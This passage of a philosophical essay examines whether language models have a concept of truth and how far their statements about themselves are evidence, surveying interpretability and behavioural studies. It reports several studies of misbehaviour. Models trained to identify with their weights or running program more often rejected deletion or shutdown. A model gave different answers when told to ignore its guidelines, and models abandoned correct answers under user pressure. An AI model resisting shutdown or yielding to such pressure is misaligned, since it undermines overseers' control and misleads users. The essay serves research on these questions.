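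Ying and colleagues tested their general and narrow directions this way on 1,024 factual questions, measuring how strongly an 8-billion-parameter Llama model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one. On a logarithmic scale, pushing along the narrow directions increased this preference slightly, by 0.05 on average, while pushing along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. If a single concept of truth guided the model's answers, we would expect the general direction to matter most. But the general direction also reflected sycophancy, which had little to do with these questions, and the effects were too small to reliably change any answers. The result is a reason to doubt that this particular direction is the model's concept of truth, but not a reason to doubt that the model has such a concept.

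Schouten and colleagues' experiment is closer to what interests Piet. They gave models pairs of sentences about a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". They then moved the activations for the first sentence along a truth direction and measured where the activations for the second fell along it. Their results suggest that the first sentence's position helps determine the second's. So the truth direction seems to be used in inference in these models, as one would expect of a representation of truth.

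### Whether the answers hang together

A model can also give a correct answer consistently and still be easily misled. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy on them fell to 33.8%.

They suspected that an answer is sturdier if the model also knows related facts. If the answer names a mathematician who held a certain office, for example, related facts might include details of his career. They collected about eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts. To score a fact, they multiplied the model's success rate on the main question by the geometric mean of its success rates on the related ones. If it always gets the main question right and gets two related ones right 90% and 40% of the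 time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Xu and colleagues then compared the facts with the highest and lowest scores among those the model had answered with perfect consistency. In four models, wrong answers from other speakers reduced accuracy by 11% to 19% for the top 35% of facts, which were the more connected ones, and by 23% to 29% for the bottom 35%. A person may also give in to a unanimous group while privately thinking that everyone else is wrong, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model had no stable representation of the fact. Xu and colleagues looked only at answers, and a probe might have helped settle this.

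Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that stronger models gave more coherent answers. They asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. In one area, the questions were about whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder estimated a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

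These results support describing capable models as having beliefs, at least in such tasks. If they have beliefs, Asay would say they also have the concept of truth. Davidson would want to know whether a model can also recognise that one of its beliefs was mistaken, and a stable estimate of a patient's risk doesn't show that.

### When to speak of a concept

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation inside a model belief-like. It should be accurate, coherent across related claims, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. They treat these as matters of degree. The truth directions do well on accuracy for simple facts. The evidence for coherence and use is moderate, and the evidence for uniformity is the most doubtful, since the directions change with the layer, the instruction and the kind of claim.

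Some philosophers think it is misguided to look for representations of truth in language models. Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that when we ask a model a question, we are asking which words are likely to come next in human text. He adds that people learn language in a community with which they share a world, and a model doesn't. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants rather than for believing truths, but keeping track of the truth helped them survive and reproduce. Predicting text may likewise be easier for a model that keeps track of what is true. This is a good reply to the claim that models couldn't represent truth, but experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

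*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues instead that when a model produces "P is true", we shouldn't take this as a claim that P corresponds to a reality outside language, because "true" only expresses the model's beliefs. Deflationists say something similar about people without concluding that people lack the concept of truth. But if "true" only expressed the model's beliefs, it would mean no more than "I think so too", which Piet had to rule out in Mara's case.

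He ruled it out with thoughts about claims whose content Mara didn't know, and most experiments on models include nothing comparable. They show at best that a model marks particular sentences as true or false. Such a mark might be like the state of Evans's rat, which can keep the rat away from a food but do nothing else. A person who has the concept of truth can also think that everything in a report is right, or that one entry in a ledger is wrong, and draw conclusions from that thought.

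Researchers could test this by extending Schouten and colleagues' experiment. They could give a model five unfamiliar claims from an accountant's report, followed by the sentence "Everything in the report is right", and then push the activations for that sentence towards "false". If the model uses a general representation of truth, its confidence in all five claims and in whatever follows from them should fall, while its confidence in unrelated claims should not change. If the sentence were instead "Exactly one claim in the report is wrong", evidence against one of the five should increase the model's confidence in the other four. If both tests gave these results across many subjects, and pushing the activations in random directions did not, it would be reasonable to say that the model has a concept of truth.

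## What a language model's statements about its own concepts show

Suppose a language model passes both tests on the accountant's report, and a user then asks whether it has a concept of truth. The model answers, "As an AI, I have no concept of truth." This resembles Mara's case, except that Piet could assume Mara believed what she said. A model may produce the same sentence for reasons that have nothing to do with how it handles true and false claims. So we need to find out why the model produced the sentence before we ask whether the sentence is correct.

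### Three possible sources

A model that says it has no concept of truth may have learned the sentence from its training text. People have written essays arguing that chatbots have no idea of truth, and stories in which a robot says something similar about itself. A model that continues such a story writes the robot's lines much as a novelist would. Asking whether the model is sincere makes little sense, because it would write "I have kept this lighthouse for forty years" just as readily if the story were about a lighthouse keeper.

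Alternatively, the developer may have trained the model to give this answer during post-training, the later stage that uses example conversations and rewards answers people prefer. If the examples show an assistant modestly denying that it understands truth, the model learns to do the same. It isn't lying if it doesn't know whether it understands truth, but its denial is then evidence only of what the developer wants it to say.

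A trained answer could still be sincere in a thin sense, if the model kept giving it however the question was worded and nothing inside the model represented the opposite. Researchers might try to check this with a probe, as Sturgeon and colleagues did with Darwin's false beliefs. But researchers build probes from statements they already know to be true or false, and they don't know which concepts a model has.

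The sentence may also be a real report, meaning it depends on the state it describes. If the model had handled truth differently, it would have answered the same question differently. This is closest to the sincerity of a person who says something because she believes it. The report could still be mistaken, as Mara's may be.

### Where one denial came from

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the origin of a similar sentence, a model's denial that it is conscious. She mainly used a small version of OLMo 2, a model whose developer has published its training data and several intermediate versions. She counted how often certain phrases occur in two large collections of text used to teach models to predict words, and in the much smaller collections used for post-training. The numbers are occurrences per billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word):

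| Phrase | Older text collection | Newer text collection | Example conversations | Preferred and rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Šekrst had expected OLMo 2 to pick up the denial from the newer collection, which already contained conversations with chatbots, but it didn't. She measured how likely the model was to continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings". The probability was about 0.001 after four trillion tokens of ordinary text, and rose to 0.25 after about 0.65 billion tokens of example conversations. The model could already write a chatbot character that talked about itself, but it did so mostly when prompted for a story. The example conversations made this its normal way of answering.

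The next stage trained the model on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. This reduced how often the model claimed to be conscious when asked directly, from 25% to 12%. Whoever compares the answers sees only the text, so if the model were conscious and its denial false, this procedure would not reveal the mistake.

Nobody knows how to check from outside whether a model is conscious. But if having a concept is a competence, a developer could discover that a model's denial of having the concept of truth was false by giving it tasks like the ones Piet devised for Mara. A developer who rewards answers because they sound modest won't discover this, since that doesn't involve running the tasks.

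The OLMo 2 model in this study had about a billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use. Šekrst couldn't trace the same sentence in models whose developers keep their training data private. Her counts show where a denial can come from, but denials in other developers' models may have a different source.

### One model with several answers

The finished OLMo 2 model also changed its answer when Šekrst changed the wording. She collected 25 answers to each prompt. When she asked "Are you conscious?", the model denied it 23 times. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious 19 times. When she demanded one word and no hedging, it denied being conscious 15 times and claimed to be conscious 9 times. She also asked it to write a diary entry as itself, and in 24 of 25 entries it described a human life, with birdsong in the morning or a run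 through the park.

In another part of the study, Šekrst asked the model about ten aspects of inner life in five ways. The model denied having them in 59% of its answers to plain questions, and in 92% when the prompt first said that it had no inner life. It claimed to have an inner life in 8% of its answers to plain questions when the prompt included the special markers that show whose turn it is in a chat, and in 32% when the markers were left out.

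Some of this variation is harmless. A request for a diary calls for a certain kind of writing, and a person who has to answer in one word may leave out her doubts. A person might also accept a false premise about an abstract matter. If Piet began a question to Mara with "since you have no concept of truth", she might go along with it, but if her head was pounding and he began with "since you have no headache", she would object. So a shift from 59% to 92% counts less against a statement about concepts than against a statement about pain.

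The effect of telling the model to ignore its guidelines is harder to excuse. If Mara denied having the concept when Piet asked her plainly, but claimed to have it when he told her to forget her principles, he would suspect that she was guessing what he wanted to hear. The earlier version of OLMo 2, which had not been trained beyond the example conversations, claimed to be conscious in three of 25 answers to this instruction. Later training made the model less likely to claim consciousness when asked plainly and more likely to claim it when told to ignore its guidelines. The model seems to have learned a rule about how to answer certain prompts, since it would be surprising if it had become both more and less convinced that it was conscious.

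### Denials across 115 models

OLMo 2 is only one family of models. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) tested 115 models from more than 25 providers in 4,595 conversations, about 40 per model. The benchmark, DenialBench, covers consciousness and preferences rather than truth. The paper is a preprint that an independent researcher wrote with Anthropic's model Claude, one of the systems it discusses.

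In each conversation, DeTure asked the model to choose a creative writing task purely for its own enjoyment, had it do the task, and then asked what its thinking had been like, using 16 scales such as "automatic" to "intentional". Another model classified each answer as a denial or not, and people checked a sample of the classifications.

Models denied having preferences in 11% of conversations, and in 18% they denied having experiences in the final part. The rates differed greatly between models. In both parts, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models gave denials in 82% to 95% of conversations, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations but denied having experiences in 85%. Because models from the same provider tended to behave alike, DeTure concludes that denial is a policy that each laboratory chooses. This is plausible, and Šekrst's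 counts show how such a policy could get into a model, but DeTure didn't look at any training data, and models from one company also share many other features.

DeTure also claims that models that deny having preferences avoid the *word* "consciousness" but still write about the idea, for example in a story about the room you exist in when no one is prompting you. If so, they would be using an idea they disown, which is close to the question about Mara. But the evidence is weak. Models that had denied having preferences chose themes connected with consciousness in 31% of conversations, compared with 53% for models that hadn't. The claim that the idea was present anyway rests on another model's reading of 100 writing tasks about things like thresholds, archives and silence. Many human writers like these subjects too, and we don't take that as evidence that they are describing themselves.

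DeTure also argues that a model trained to deny its preferences can't be trusted about other things it says about itself. The benchmark doesn't test this, which would require comparing what models say about themselves with what they do.

### Descriptions that fit other models just as well

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison for nine kinds of behaviour, including giving in to pressure, lying and breaking rules. They measured how often each model showed each behaviour in different situations, then asked it to predict those rates. For example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user objected. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never do this in any subject, so its predictions didn't help identify the subjects where it did.

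Blandfort and Pawar tested twelve versions of models from six laboratories. They scored the models' predictions about themselves by correlation with their behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship. The predictions scored 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they were shown the exact questions from the behavioural test. The same models' answers about what "capable AI agents in general" would do predicted each model's behaviour at least as well, scoring 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35.

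When a model describes itself, it seems to be mostly describing chatbots in general. Asking about the model itself changed the answers only for harmful behaviour, where models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description to go on. Larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own, though the comparison couldn't rule out a small improvement.

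If a model says "I have no concept of truth", we can easily check what lies behind the statement by asking the same model whether chatbots in general have one. If it always gives the same answer about them as about itself, its statement probably expresses a theory about chatbots. The theory, and therefore the statement, might be right, but the model would have no special authority on the matter, since a person who had read the same essays could say the same thing.

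### What models can report from the inside

Other research suggests that models have limited access to their own workings. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether an answer would flatter the user. As a control, they used other models trained on records of the first model's behaviour. The models predicted their own answers better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that an outsider lacks.

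Blandfort and Pawar trained four models in a similar way and found that a model that learned to predict its answers to single prompts didn't become better at describing its general tendencies. The training also changed how the models behaved, so afterwards they were partly describing how they had behaved before it. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a feature of one answer is already present in the computation that produces the answer, so training can teach the model to report it, but a tendency that shows up only across hundreds of situations isn't present in any single computation.

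If having the concept of truth is an ability to think many different thoughts about claims on any subject, a model is badly placed to say whether it has the concept, because no single computation contains all of those thoughts. The model may be able to report that it has just found an error, but it would have to infer from many such cases that it has the concept.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can report what is active inside them. He inserted the activation pattern for a known concept, such as "bread", into a model and checked whether the model's description of itself changed to mention that concept. Šekrst writes that the strongest models succeeded about 20% of the time under favourable conditions and almost never reported a pattern that wasn't there. She counts this as a report that really does depend on an internal state, because the researcher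 identifies the state without relying on anything the model says about itself. The ability is unreliable, though, and concerns only what is active at that moment.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, presents a method for finding which concepts a model is ready to put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the method measures how much each activation affects what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), locates the J-space in a band of layers in the middle of the model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it with the small part of human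 brain activity that people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues report that a model can use what is in the J-space for many purposes. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. When they kept Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost some of its more demanding abilities. In this respect, what is in the J-space is more like a belief than like the state of Evans's rat.

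We could learn more about truth from the method than from a direct question. Suppose a model reads a ledger with one bad entry, and "wrong" appears in the J-space before the model has written anything. This would be some evidence that the model has a thought about the entry that it can express and reason with, like Mara's "that can't be right". If the model found the bad entry just as reliably but nothing similar appeared in the J-space, it might be following a rule that it can't put into words, as we do with grammar. The model wouldn't have reported that it has a concept of truth in either case. To do that, it would also have to recognise its thought about the entry as a use of the concept.

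### When training changes both the description and the behaviour

A model's description of itself can also affect what it does. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models to give different accounts of what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the account, "I" was the file of numbers the model learned in training, the program running at the moment, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. Each account had 1,200 short dialogues, from which they removed anything that expressed a wish, a value or an intention.

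They then described a maintainer who wanted to make a permanent change, and asked the model whether it approved. Models that had learned to identify with their file of numbers became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete every copy of it. Those that had learned to identify with the running program became 52 points more likely to reject a plan to stop it. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models became less likely to object to changes in other things, so they hadn't become more protective of everything. Sentences about what "I" means had changed the models' answers about what should happen. But the models were only choosing between written options, so we don't know whether they would do anything to prevent a real deletion.

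Training a model to say "I have no concept of truth" might make it pay less attention to truth. If the model then left a convenient false figure in the accounts, this wouldn't show that its denial had been accurate all along. The training could have produced both the denial and the behaviour, and the model might have had the concept before the training.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a case in which training changed models' statements without much affecting their knowledge. They trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One set was written as if by someone who believed she was incapable, and another as if by someone who believed she was capable. None of the reactions answered factual questions.

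The models then answered factual questions. When they had to choose an answer, the "incapable" and "capable" versions scored within 2.2 percentage points of each other. When they could also choose "I don't know", the incapable versions chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both versions had answered correctly. They were also more likely to stop after hearing that an answer was wrong. A test that counted every "I don't know" as ignorance would have greatly underestimated what the incapable versions knew.

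A model trained to deny having the concept of truth might avoid the words "true" and "wrong", or refuse to judge claims, and still be able to find an incorrect entry in a ledger.

### Testing a denied concept directly

To find out, we need an experiment that changes what a model says about itself and measures the ability it claims or denies. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, though they studied minds rather than truth. They used three small models that tended to deny having minds and whose refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in the activations. Removing this direction raised the models' average rating of their own minds from 2.2 to 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. When the researchers instead pushed the activations along a direction associated with claims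 of consciousness, the average rose to 7.0.

The models were also tested on how well they could work out what people in stories think, including what one character believes about another's beliefs. Removing the refusal direction lowered scores on one test by 1.4 percentage points and raised them on another by 0.2, and neither change was statistically significant. The models' ability to reason about other minds therefore stayed roughly the same, even though their statements about their own minds changed a great deal.

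The absence of a significant difference doesn't prove that nothing changed. In an earlier version of the comparison, published in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), Kim, Street and colleagues found that scores on one of these tests fell by about 4 points, just short of significance. They also say that suppressing claims of consciousness did make the models they first studied worse at such tasks, but that this changed with newer models. Kim and colleagues built the consciousness direction from the difference between answers that claim consciousness and answers that deny it. Šekrst objects that pushing a model along this direction may therefore change only its tendency to give one kind of answer.

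More important for Mara, these models denied having minds but did not deny having the concept of a mind, so they are like the people who think that minds end at death. Kim and colleagues also found that each model rated its own mind about the same as it rated chatbots' minds, both before and after the changes. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that self-descriptions are mostly about chatbots in general.

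A better experiment for our purposes would start with one open model and make four copies. Each copy would learn from several hundred short dialogues:

- In one set, the assistant says that it has no concept of truth.
- In another, it says that it has one.
- In a third, it says that it has no concept of zugzwang, to show whether denying *any* concept makes the model more timid.
- In the last, it talks about the weather, to show what the extra training does by itself.

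None of the dialogues would show anyone judging a claim or refusing to judge one. As in Hao and Ho's study, any change in how a copy judged claims would then have to come from what it had learned to say about itself.

All four copies would then get the tasks that Piet used to separate truth from usefulness, agreement and good evidence. They would find two errors that cancel out, judge a lie that happens to be right, and work out what follows if exactly one claim in a report is wrong. Each task would have one form in which the model has to say which claims are true or wrong, and another in which it has to act on the answer without using any truth term. In an example of the second form, a firm's report lists two vans, stock worth 31,000 euros and 4,000 euros owed in tax. The model learns that exactly one of these claims is wrong, and that the vans and the stock have been checked. It then has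 to decide whether to pay the 4,000 euros now or ask for a new calculation.

Suppose the original model gets 90% of the answers right in both forms. If the copy that denies having the concept still gets about 90% in both, the training has changed only how it describes itself, as far as these tasks can measure. If it gets 60% when it has to use a truth term but 89% when it only has to act, it can still tell what is true but has become less likely to say so, much as Wu's models became less likely to give answers they knew. If it falls to 60% in both forms, but still does arithmetic as well as before and the other copies are unaffected, the training has weakened its use of the concept of truth and so made the denial closer to correct.

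Researchers could also run the experiment in the opposite direction, leaving the model's training alone and disrupting whatever representation it uses in the ledger tasks. They would have to identify that representation from the tasks, not from anything the model says about its concepts. If the disruption made the model fail the tasks, they could ask it again, in the same words, whether it has a concept of truth. If its answer changed, but did not change after random disruptions of the same size, that would be evidence that the answer had depended on the ability to do the tasks. Given what we know now, the answer would more likely stay the same, because models seem to describe themselves by relying on a general picture of chatbots.

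### What a denial or a claim is evidence of

A statement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that we would be less likely to hear it if the claim were false. Suppose post-training makes a model deny having a concept of truth 92 times out of 100, whether or not it has the concept. A denial then doesn't change the odds that the model lacks the concept, since 92/92 is 1. If models with the concept denied having it only 46 times out of 100, a denial would double those odds, since 92/46 is 2. None of these studies gives us a reason to think that models with the concept deny having it less often than models without it.

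The same reasoning applies when a model says, "Yes, I understand what truth is." A developer can train a model to say this as easily as to deny it, and a user can often get this answer by changing the question. The answer "I'm not sure whether I have such a concept" may also come from training. Šekrst notes, for example, that Anthropic asks Claude in its published guidelines to express uncertainty about whether it is conscious.

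All three answers are evidence about the model's training and the prompt. If every model from one company denies having a concept of truth and every model from another claims to have one, we have probably learned what the two companies prefer their assistants to say. An answer may also help us predict what the model will do next, since Hao and Ho found that models tend to act in line with the account of themselves they have learned, at least in written choices. But an answer doesn't settle whether the model has the concept, and it can be true or false whatever its source.

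Piet could learn something by asking Mara what she meant, because she was trying to tell him something about herself. A model's explanation of its denial may come from the same training as the denial, so even a long and thoughtful explanation adds little evidence. A more informative test is to give the model the accountant's report, tell it that exactly one claim is wrong, and check whether its output includes a request for a new tax calculation.
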